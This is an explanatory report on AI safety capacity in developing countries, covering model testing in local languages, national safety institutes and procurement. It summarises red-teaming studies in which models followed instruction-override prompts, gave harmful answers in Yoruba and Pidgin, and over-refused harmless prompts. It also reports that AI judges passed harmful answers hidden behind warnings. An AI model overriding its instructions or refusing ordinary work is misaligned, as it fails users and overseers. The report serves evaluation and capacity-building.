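# AI Safety and Responsible AI in the Global South: National Capacity, Inclusion and the Role of Science Academies

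## What safety capacity is, and which countries lack it

Safety capacity is a country's ability to check whether AI systems work there, oversee how people use them, and respond when something goes wrong. Most countries use systems that companies elsewhere designed, trained and tested, and their ministries, banks, hospitals and schools often come to depend on these systems before anyone in the country has checked them. Governments, foundations, universities and science academies in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean are trying to build this capacity, with very unequal resources.

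Safety capacity is a pressing issue in late 2026 because the most capable models come from a few firms in the United States and China, and people use them nearly everywhere. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told reporters in November that "the risk can travel anywhere and the capacity is not there", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

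### The terms

The Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. It is a political grouping, and its membership is disputed. Everyone includes Kenya, but only some writers include China and Singapore.

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The harms range from dangerous capabilities and loss of human control to failures in everyday use, such as a chatbot telling a pregnant woman to take the wrong dose of a drug. People disagree about how much of that range the term should cover. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The UN General Assembly set up the panel of 40 experts from all regions in August 2025.

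Responsible AI is the practice of building and using AI so that it is fair, accountable, lawful and suited to the people it affects. For example, a bank practises responsible AI when it explains why its model rejected a loan application and lets the applicant appeal. Responsible AI overlaps a good deal with AI safety. A medical AI product that works badly in a minority language, for instance, is both unfair and dangerous.

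An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how often it fails and how it behaves. For example, doctors might put 500 patients' questions to a chatbot and mark the answers. Assurance is broader and uses tests, audits, standards or certification to check and show that a system does what its maker claims and is safe enough for its use, as when an independent auditor certifies a diagnostic tool for hospitals. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN scientific panel, has called for "system-level assurance", which covers the AI and the system around it, such as the nurse who reads alerts from a clinic's chatbot.

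An AI safety institute is a public body, or a public programme spread over several bodies, that tests AI systems and develops ways to test them. The United States founded one inside its national standards agency in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (Cai and Guan, 2026, *The Differentiated Global South*).

### The parts of capacity

A country can have some parts of safety capacity and lack others. Suppose a health ministry wants to buy a foreign company's chatbot for its maternity clinics. Women would text it questions, and it would answer them or tell them to see a midwife. The ministry would have to work through much of what the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends to governments that buy AI.

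The ministry needs someone who can test the product. That person first finds out how well the clinics answer such questions now, because the Bank advises governments to compare an AI system with the best available alternative rather than with perfection. They then ask the company how it built the model and whose data it used. The usual document for this is a model card, a short standard description that companies provide voluntarily but that a buyer can require in a contract. This work doesn't need a department of computer scientists. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body's 2024 report, likewise says that not every society needs people who can build models, but those that buy or borrow them still need basic skills to understand their limits.

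Even baseline capacity is scarce. In a World Bank survey, 80 per cent of the low- and lower-middle-income countries surveyed reported having no means of evaluating how well government AI performs, or only basic ones, such as usage statistics. This figure is rough because the sample was 24 countries and officials were describing their own governments.

The testers also need access to the model. The company will probably run the chatbot on its own servers, where the ministry's staff can type in questions and read the answers but cannot examine the training data or stop the company from changing the model the week after the test. If the model is open, the testers can download its weights (the numbers that training fixes), put any number of questions to their own copy, and know that it has not changed in the meantime. Cai and Guan caution that most models labelled "open source" come without their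 training data or technical specifications, and conclude that countries can adapt them but cannot independently audit them, which is somewhat too strong given the testing that a copy allows. A buyer with access to neither the chatbot nor the weights has to rely on the developer's own claims about safety. The Next Web (2026) reported the UN scientific panel's observation that developers still run many of the safety assessments themselves.

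Computing power matters less to this ministry than talk of an AI divide usually suggests. To put a few thousand questions to a chatbot, it needs only an ordinary laptop and some money for the vendor's fees. It would need specialised chips, steady electricity and engineers if it wanted to host an open model itself, perhaps to keep patients' messages inside the country. The gap between countries in hosting capacity is very large. Cai and Guan put the number of data centres in the whole of Africa at about 260, against 4,438 in the United States, and the UN's AI Advisory Body found in 2024 that none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. These counts are a poor guide to who can test AI, because they reflect the capacity to build and host it.

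Local test data is harder to get than a laptop. The ministry needs the questions that women in its own clinics ask, in their own words, and answers that its own clinicians accept as correct. The World Bank recommends testing on data from the place where the system will run and checking results for each relevant group, region and facility, since a good average can hide a district where the chatbot misses the signs of pre-eclampsia. Producing the correct answers takes time and expert knowledge, and the clinics are short of the midwives who could do it. *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the UN panel's finding that investment is scarcest in data and its governance. The ministry also cannot rely much on research from elsewhere, because by the Bank's count only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality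 or efficiency of care.

If the tests go badly, a public body must have the legal power to refuse the product, or to suspend it if the clinics already use it. This body could be a medicines regulator, a data protection authority or an AI safety institute. Rich countries have gaps here too. According to OECD figures cited in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026), 83 per cent of the OECD's mostly wealthy member states have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before a system goes into use.

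Incident response begins after the launch. The chatbot's answers may get worse as the company updates the model or medical guidance changes. The clinics need a way to report errors, a record of what the chatbot told each patient, and a fallback for when they switch it off. They also need protection against attackers, who now have AI tools too. According to the World Bank, in December 2025 hackers used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to attack government agencies in Mexico and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

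In a widely quoted comparison of this part of capacity, the Bank reports that high-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams, whereas only six low-income countries have a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the field's leading international association. According to Global Issues, Gill shortened this to 500 teams against six. That is misleading, because the six are countries, and a country may have a team outside the forum. The teams also handle general cybersecurity, so a nurse who caught the chatbot giving dangerous advice about bleeding would have no reason to call one.

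How much of this the ministry can write into the contract depends on its buying power. The World Bank wants governments to own the records and settings that a system accumulates, to be able to move them to another supplier, and to keep the right to reopen the contract to competition. It warns that a cheap pilot or a donor's package often determines the choice of vendor before any tender, because it leaves the clinics dependent on one product. Public purchasing amounts to between 15 and 22 per cent of national income in many developing countries, which the Bank believes gives governments strong influence over suppliers. This argument is weak for a small country, because that share includes roads and vaccines, and a company with customers all over the world can do without one ministry's maternity clinics. Joint purchasing is more promising. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, improved poorer countries'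 access to vaccines by combining the demand of many small buyers, and the Bank proposes that governments do the same for AI tools that meet common standards.

### How wide the gap is

The best-known figure on exclusion comes from the UN's AI Advisory Body, which found in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were party to none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them. The sample left out the UN's own resolutions and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, in which developing countries do take part, so the figure shows absence from some initiatives, not from all international discussion of AI governance. It also measures only membership, and joining an initiative does not give a government people who can test a chatbot. Cai and Guan argue that real inclusion means enabling countries to evaluate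 models, regulate procurement, build datasets and get computing power.

Seats and capacity are still connected, because those who test AI systems tend to set the standards. American companies attracted $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment worldwide in 2025, and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, according to Stanford University figures reproduced by Cai and Guan. They argue that countries with that much industry are better placed to turn their companies' safety practices and evaluation methods into standards that everyone else follows in practice.

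Internet access limits all of it. The UN's telecommunication agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, are online in 2026 and that 2 billion are not. Wang Qibing (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. AI can still affect people who are offline. A woman without a telephone may attend a clinic where the nurse consults the chatbot, and she has less chance than anyone of noticing or reporting a mistake.

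Use of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, is growing in both the Global North and the Global South. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) reported that 22.9 per cent of people in the North and 13.1 per cent in the South used it in the first half of 2025, with the shares rising to 24.7 and 14.1 per cent in the second half. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gave 27.5 and 15.4 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 for the first quarter of 2026. Boechat quotes 28.8 and 16.2 per cent for April to June, which appear to continue the series.

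Microsoft describes the gap in use between North and South as widening, and it did grow from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points in about a year. But the ratio hardly changed, with people in the North about 1.75 times as likely to use these tools at the start of the series and about 1.78 times as likely at the end. Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for market share and internet access, so they are probably least reliable where few people use its software. For safety, the growth in use in the South matters more than the gap with the North, because each new user there relies on a system that their own government most likely cannot check.

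### Differences within the Global South

Averages for the Global South combine very different countries. Microsoft estimates that 70.1 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 63.4 per cent in Singapore used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 47.8 per cent in France. The figure for South Africa was 23.1 per cent, according to IT-Online, a South African technology site.

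Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, offer the most developed attempt to classify these countries. They group them into four types according to what each government mainly wants from AI policy and the country's capability in five areas: infrastructure; research; capital and industry; skills; and institutions and regulation. Most African Union members, including Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda, are "development-first". They have low to medium capability and treat AI as a means to better farming, schooling and health. The South-East Asian states of ASEAN, such as Indonesia and Malaysia, are "rule-balancing", with medium capability and a preference for voluntary regional guidelines. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are "sovereignty-shaping" because they have the markets or the money to pursue their own rules and infrastructure. Pacific and Caribbean islands, along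 with some small Latin American economies, are "external-embedding", meaning they mostly adopt templates from the European Union, UNESCO or regional bodies.

The health ministry would fare differently in each. In India it could turn to domestic research institutes and threaten to buy from a local firm. In Kenya it might see the chatbot as a way to reach women who have no midwife, and resist any rule that delayed it. In Malaysia it could work from ASEAN's guide, but the guide is voluntary and the ministry would still need its own staff to apply it. On a Pacific island it might have a well-drafted rule on high-risk AI, copied from abroad, but nobody to carry out the test the rule requires.

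The types are Cai and Guan's own judgement, and they concede that countries can fit more than one. Singapore, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are rich, and Cai and Guan regard the two Gulf states as hubs built on capital rather than typical members of the South. A larger problem is that the pillars measure a country's general strength in AI. Model evaluation is only one of several skills counted under talent, so a country could score well on data centres and investment and still have no one to test the AI its hospitals buy.

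Many governments would not make testing their first priority. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, written for the South Centre, a research body that belongs to developing countries, Danish (2026) points to shortages of infrastructure, skills and data governance, unequal access to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), and the small share of AI's profits that reaches the countries supplying data. Cai and Guan likewise argue that for most of these countries, catastrophic risk from frontier models is a lower priority than crop warnings, public health and schooling. But crop warnings and maternity chatbots can be wrong, and governments need testers and local data to find out, whatever they think of the larger dangers. Small states could share that work through their regional organisations, though Cai and Guan doubt that this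 will be enough, because the countries that most need to coordinate are the least able to pay for it.

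## Testing AI systems in local languages and conditions

A ministry that wants to know whether a maternity chatbot is safe in Kiswahili or Telugu has to test it in that language, because good results in English don't guarantee good results in other languages. Several research teams and a group of government institutes have run safety tests in African and Asian languages, using methods similar enough to describe as one procedure.

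### How a test is made

Testers first choose which harms to look for. Standard English-language tests cover subjects that matter everywhere, such as violent crime and privacy, but omit others that matter a great deal locally. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested chatbots in 12 South Asian languages with nine categories of prompt, including caste and gender discrimination, religious provocation and false health advice. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, because refusing to answer an ordinary question is also a failure.

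The easiest way to produce test prompts in local languages is to translate an English set by machine. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used the AI model Claude Opus to translate 199 harmful prompts, drawn at random from an existing dataset, into five Indian languages, and had native speakers check a small sample. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put more work into their prompts for *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. They wrote 228 of their 400 prompts for Nigeria themselves, on matters such as political rumours that spread through WhatsApp, and adapted the other 172 from English sets by adding Nigerian institutions and ethnic groups. A linguist then corrected a machine translation into Yoruba, and a speaker of Nigerian Pidgin translated the whole set into Pidgin by hand.

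Native speakers have to correct translated prompts because small errors change what a prompt tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Malay test in which a request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds innocent. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used human translators throughout, and their reviewers still replaced 28 of the 720 prompts they checked. At that rate, about 200 of the 5,280 unreviewed prompts were probably faulty too.

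The testers then enter each prompt in a new conversation, with the same settings every time, and store the answers. Anyanwu and colleagues set the model's randomness to zero so that others could reproduce their results.

Grading takes the most labour. Ideally, two native speakers grade every answer independently, using written rules, and a third person settles their disagreements. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, defined an answer as safe if it declined a dangerous request or gave harmless information, and as unsafe if, for example, it gave dangerous advice or incited violence. The study added local guidelines for subjects that are sensitive among Hausa speakers, and used another AI model to judge the answers by these rules. Many teams use an AI judge to save time, and careful ones have people regrade a sample to check the judge's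 reliability.

The usual measure of agreement between two graders is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Researchers commonly call anything above 0.6 substantial.

Finally, the testers run the same prompts in English and compare the failure rates. Anyanwu and colleagues also recorded whether the model had understood each prompt. Without that check, a model that answers a dangerous question with gibberish appears safe.

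### Why translation is not enough

Rachel Sibande, who works on AI in Africa for the Gates Foundation, gave an example from Malawi at a conference session in February 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A pregnant woman tells an advice service that her waters have broken and should therefore go to a health facility. But the expression in her language literally means "I have thrown away water". A model trained mostly on English medical text may miss the emergency.

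A translated test could easily miss it too, because the translator starts from the English sentence "my waters have broken" and may well choose a textbook phrase that the model recognises. The chatbot would then pass the test but still misunderstand women who use the everyday expression. Only test questions taken from women's own messages would catch the problem.

Translated prompts also carry over foreign settings. Some of the Telugu prompts that Vij and colleagues used had been translated from Japanese via English and were about pupils at Japanese high schools. One model garbled a pupil's name and school into "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School", then declined to share private information about individuals. The refusal was correct, but the model had not understood the question. A Cantonese prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was useless as a test, because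 the Canadian team graded by Canadian law and the copyright had expired in Canada.

Testers must also decide which variety of a language, such as Kiswahili or Farsi, to use. Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Language Hub, told the same session as Sibande that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak quite differently. The team that prepared the Farsi prompts for Vij and colleagues used formal Farsi, but conceded that people may well type to chatbots in informal Farsi, which differs substantially. A ministry that tested its chatbot only in textbook Kiswahili would learn little about how it responds to a teenage mother in Nairobi.

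### The joint test of 2025

The Malay, Telugu, Cantonese and Farsi tests were part of a joint exercise by the international network of safety institutes, in which Kenya is the only African member. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise in February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

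The full set contained 699 prompts: 251 were attempts to make the model ignore its instructions, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The participants produced more than 6,000 new translations of these prompts, covering only part of the set in some languages, including Farsi and Cantonese. They tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2, both of which anyone can download. The published results label them Model A and Model B without revealing which is which.

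On average, human graders accepted 85.1 per cent of Model A's answers and 73.7 per cent of Model B's. Safeguards are often weaker in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training AI, and the UN scientific panel repeated this point in November 2026, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. In this exercise the difference was modest and uneven. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English results, and on privacy the models did worse in English than in several other languages. The models were weakest at resisting prompts that tried to override their instructions, and at least one model gave acceptable answers to these only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili the two models' results differed by as much as 31 percentage points within one category of harm. A Kenyan ministry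 choosing between them would have needed each model's Kiswahili figures, because an average of the two would have hidden this gap.

The results probably make the models look safer in Telugu than they are. One of the two models replied to more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English, and both produced invented or irrelevant text, much of which the grader marked harmless because it had nothing to do with the question. The Canadian team responsible for Telugu thought the models should have answered most of the prompts by saying they didn't understand the language, which they almost never did. Kenya's graders likewise found Kiswahili answers that repeated the prompt, switched to English or addressed a different question.

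A third model also graded the answers so that the institutes could compare its grades with those given by people. The grades differed in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French and 6.7 in Korean. In the other four languages, including Kiswahili, they differed in no more than 5 per cent of cases. Most often, the model had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help.

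An overall rate of agreement can hide how serious such mistakes are, as the Japanese team's detailed counts show. On 400 answers from one model, people and the judge agreed 90 per cent of the time about whether the answer was acceptable. But people rejected 81 answers, and the judge caught only 41 of those. The model failed 20 per cent of the time by the human count and 10 per cent by the judge's. The kappa works out at 0.62, which is "substantial" by the usual convention, even though the judge missed about half of the bad answers. With the other model, the judge caught 11 of 30 bad answers.

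The true agreement may be even lower. According to the Japanese team, graders could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. Telugu had a single grader, and most of the other languages had few.

In July 2025 the network ran a further exercise on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, with chapters on Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that automated grading was least reliable in these three languages. The low disagreement in Kiswahili a few months earlier therefore did not justify relying on automated grading in that language. Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise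 published by November 2026.

Kenya's staff graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the first exercise and wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the second, but Adan and colleagues found no record that they ran a model in either. The leading institutes ran the models, and Kenya's tasks were scored with tools that others had designed. Adan and colleagues treat this as a lack of control that more resources on the same terms would not fix. Their own evidence is a little less bleak. Canada, a rich country, played much the same part as Kenya, and the documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. The models, prompts and testing software from the multilingual exercise are also all public, so Kenya could in principle repeat that test without anyone's permission if it had the computing power.

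### Studies in Indian and Nigerian languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's test was much broader than the joint test. They gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Odia and Urdu, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the 60,000 answers. It classified 50.5 per cent as safe, 18.7 per cent as unsafe, 12.4 per cent as ambiguous and 18.4 per cent as refusals.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Unsafe answers made up 1.0 per cent of the total for Grok-3 and 2.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, but 45.5 per cent for Mistral 7B and 49.5 per cent for Qwen 1.5. The last two are small open models, the kind a ministry could host itself most cheaply. Mistral 7B also refused 61.6 per cent of the harmless prompts in Punjabi.

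Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give most weight to a different figure: a model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all twelve language versions only 12.8 per cent of the time. This sounds worse than it is, because a single mismatch counts as disagreement. If each version independently had an 84 per cent chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, all twelve would match only about one time in eight. Some of the mismatches must also be grading errors. When bilingual people regraded 3,000 of the answers, their agreement with GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.64. That is close to the level at which the Japanese judge missed half the bad answers, although the figures are only roughly comparable because this study used four labels instead of two. The results are good evidence that safety varies with language, but not that it changes in nearly nine cases out of ten.

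Anyanwu and colleagues had two native speakers of each language grade the answers, 2,160 in total and 120 for each model in each language. Agreement between the graders, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 1.00. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful answer and the percentage of Yoruba prompts that the model understood.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Nigerian Pidgin | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
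|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60 | 48 | 25 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 12 | 6 | 92 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18 | 23 | 41 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 46 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13 | 28 | 1 | 8 |

Qwen3 had the lowest rate of harmful answers in Yoruba, but it understood almost none of the prompts. In Pidgin, where it understood 87 per cent of the prompts, its rate of harmful answers was 28 per cent. If a developer improves a model's Yoruba but neglects its safeguards, the model could therefore become more dangerous to its users before it becomes safer.

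GPT-4o Mini is the clearest case of safeguards failing to carry over from English to Yoruba. It understood most of the Yoruba prompts but gave more than twice as many harmful answers as in English. With 120 answers per language, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini's results show that a model can understand Yoruba well and remain about as safe as in English. Its share of harmful answers fell from 13 per cent in English to 6 per cent in Yoruba, but that difference could be due to chance. Aya 101 did badly on both comprehension and safety, although its makers trained it on 101 languages including Yoruba, so a long list of supported languages does not guarantee either.

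The comprehension scores may also be unreliable. GPT-4o Mini scored 50 per cent for understanding English, lower than its score for Yoruba, which is hard to believe. The graders may have counted some refusals as failures to understand.

### What a test costs

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri covered 12 of India's 22 official languages. A rough calculation indicates what it would take to test one chatbot in all 22.

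Suppose that the chatbot gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of prompts in English, and the testers want to be able to detect a rate of 15 per cent in another language. They accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there (95 per cent confidence) and a 20 per cent risk of missing one that is (80 per cent power). These choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of prompts per language is:

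n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

For 22 languages, this comes to about 15,000 answers. Assuming two people grade each answer and each spends three minutes on it, grading takes about 1,500 hours.

That is less than a year's work for one full-time employee, which a large ministry could afford, but the test needs 44 people, two for each language. Each must have 34 hours to spare and be able to tell a dangerous answer from a merely clumsy one. For some languages, these people are hard to find. Anyanwu and colleagues had to start from machine translation in Yoruba, which has around 42 million speakers, because they couldn't get enough qualified annotators.

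The 1,500 hours also exclude other work and costs. Writing or correcting the prompts, at ten minutes each, would add another 2,500 hours, more than the grading itself. The testers would also have to train raters, settle disputes, grade an English comparison and pay vendor fees. All this would produce a single failure rate for one model. To get equally precise figures for each of five kinds of harm, the testers would need five times as many answers. To distinguish a failure rate of 10 per cent from one of 12 per cent, they would need about 3,800 prompts per language instead of 680.

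Testers can compare answers to the same prompt in two languages, pair by pair, which usually takes fewer prompts than comparing two unrelated samples. Using an AI judge would have reduced the human graders' work only slightly in the Japanese results. The judge never rejected an answer that people accepted, so the graders could have trusted its rejections and skipped 41 of the 400 answers. They would still have had to read the other 359 to find the bad answers it missed.

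### What these tests miss

Even a test of this size provides little information about rare failures. If a chatbot answers 680 prompts without a single harmful response, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 230, using the usual 95 per cent confidence bound. At that rate, a maternity service that handles 10,000 messages a month might send more than 40 harmful replies in that time.

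Other harms can't be seen in any single answer. Anyanwu and colleagues, like Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, sent each model one message and graded one reply, but people use chatbots for months. Sibande told the session in February that she treats her AI companion as a therapist, and asked how anyone would notice if she became too dependent on it. Chair gave the example of a farming tool that speaks to women in a man's voice, in a place where violence against women is common and nobody consulted the community beforehand. Every sentence the tool produces could be correct and harmless. To find such harms, a ministry has to go back to users after the launch and ask them.

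Results also go out of date quickly. Vij and colleagues' full report appeared in January 2026, almost a year after the tests. In October 2026, Anyanwu and colleagues published results for GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which OpenAI and Google had long since replaced. Newer models may well do better, but a buyer can't assume so without a new test. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said at the same session that companies need to keep evaluating a product after its release, because its behaviour may shift. If the ministry repeated the 22-language test every quarter, the grading alone would take 6,000 hours a year.

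Few teams in Africa have the means to retest AI systems regularly. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that all depended on grants, free computing credits or partnerships with an end date. Some did excellent work with few resources. Sunbird AI in Uganda, for example, needed only about 20 hours of specialised computing for its study of speech recognition. But none of the 12 had documented a permanent team with its own computing power and a mandate of several years, which regular retesting requires.

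Tests of this kind also reveal very little about dangerous capabilities. They can establish whether a chatbot declines to give harmful advice in Telugu, but not whether the model behind it could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Finding that out takes specialists in those fields and often closer access to the model. Language matters there too. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that developers rarely do safety training in any language but English. The companies that signed the New Delhi commitments in February 2026 acknowledged the gap. A ministry with two good graders per language can't close it, and has to rely for tests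 of dangerous capabilities on the developers or on a public institute with the staff and access to check them.

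## National AI safety institutes in India, Kenya and Brazil

Comparisons of AI safety institutes include India, Kenya and Brazil, but the three countries' arrangements are very different. India announced an institute in January 2025 and funds 13 research projects under its name, but had not formally constituted it by October 2026. Kenya belongs to the international network of safety institutes through a presidential envoy, but has no visible institute of its own. Brazil's plans are the least certain, and its AI bill mainly concerns regulators.

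| | India | Kenya | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding decision | Minister's announcement, January 2025 | None known | None known |
| Legal form | None of its own yet | None known; a government office represents the country | Not known |
| Host | IndiaAI, a division under the IT ministry | Special Envoy on Technology, Office of the President | Not known |
| Budget | No separate budget known; the programme it belongs to has 204.6 million rupees over five years | Not known | Not known |
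| Staff | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Published tests | None known | A share in the network's joint tests | None known |
| Late 2026 | 13 projects under way, formal founding still to come | Member of the network | On a list of existing and upcoming institutes |

### India's hub and spokes

The idea of an Indian institute gained support after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where more than twenty countries affirmed that safety institutes could help them manage AI risks together. India joined the ministerial statement, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, took this as a sign of political interest in a national institute.

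In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house of India's parliament, asked whether the government saw the institute as an adviser rather than a regulator, and how it would choose its members. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, answered neither question. His reply, printed in the Rajya Sabha's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), deals mostly with chips, skills and start-ups, though he said the government had consulted companies, academics and civil society about the institute's scope and operating model.

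Six weeks later the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute, along with access to more than 18,000 AI chips and a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute would do research on Indian datasets and take account of the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity. IndiaAI is the government division that runs the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme the cabinet approved in March 2024. The division was to "incubate" the institute on a hub-and-spoke model.

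In this model a small central office, the hub, decides what work is needed and gives it to outside organisations, the spokes, which already have the staff and equipment. In May 2025 IndiaAI invited universities, research bodies, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies to apply as partners, with one proposal each. Every partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the institute would assign tasks according to each partner's expertise. If the hub wanted to test health chatbots in Odia, for example, it could give the job to the cell at a university with both Odia speakers and machine-learning researchers.

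Working through university cells means a new institute does not have to hire people for 22 official languages. It also suits India because the country's best researchers would probably not leave their universities for a government office. But results from different cells are comparable only if everyone grades by the same rules. Otherwise, a health ministry could not tell whether its chatbot was more dangerous in Tamil than in Hindi or the Tamil graders were just stricter. The hub needs permanent staff to write those rules, check the graders and repeat the tests when the model changes.

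The institute's mandate covers research on tools and benchmarks, guidelines written for India, training, and preparation for more advanced systems. It includes no power to make a company hand over a model or to keep a product off the market, so the practical answer to O'Brien's question is that the institute, as designed, is advisory.

### The 13 projects

The IndiaAI Mission chose eight projects in October 2024, according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (2024). It chose five more from over 400 proposals in October 2025, according to the government's Press Information Bureau in *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). Most of the recipients are public technical universities, including several Indian Institutes of Technology and Indian Institutes of Information Technology.

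| Project | Who runs it | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Making generative models "unlearn" material | IIT Jodhpur | 2024 |
| Synthetic data to reduce bias | IIT Roorkee | 2024 |
| Reducing bias in health-care AI | National Institute of Technology Raipur | 2024 |
| Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | 2024 |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Center | 2024 |
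| Tools for assessing a model's fairness | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Center | 2024 |
| ParakhAI, a toolkit for audits with public participation | Civic Data Labs | 2024 |
| Track-LLM, a framework for testing the governance of language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Center | 2024 |
| Saakshya, deepfake detection | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | 2025 |
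| AI Vishleshak, detection of deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's forensic service | 2025 |
| Real-time detection of faked voices | IIT Kharagpur | 2025 |
| Benchmark for gender bias in farming chatbots | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | 2025 |
| Anvil, a tool for security tests of generative AI | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | 2025 |

All 13 projects came from calls for proposals that IndiaAI opened before Vaishnaw announced the institute. The second call dates from 10 December 2024. The projects are real, but they would probably exist even if Vaishnaw had never announced an institute.

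Judging by their titles, only five of the projects deal directly with checking AI systems: the fairness tools, ParakhAI, Track-LLM, the farming benchmark and Anvil. Three others detect fakes, which helps police and courts but doesn't help a hospital assess a chatbot before buying it. The five are meant to produce tools and methods, so someone would still have to use them regularly to test the models that Indians use and publish the results.

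India's AI safety programme has little money. It receives 204.6 million rupees (a little over $2 million), or 0.2 per cent of the 103.7 billion for the whole IndiaAI Mission over five years, according to figures the government gave the Rajya Sabha (2024). Divided equally among the 13 projects, that would be less than $200,000 each, with nothing left for a central staff.

Such a budget could still cover language testing. Retesting one chatbot every quarter in all 22 official languages takes roughly 6,000 hours of grading a year. At an assumed 500 rupees an hour, this would cost 3 million rupees, about 7 per cent of the programme's average yearly budget. Writing the prompts and managing the graders would add to the cost, but India could afford a modest testing service well before a laboratory that checks frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

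### Why India "must urgently get" an institute it already announced

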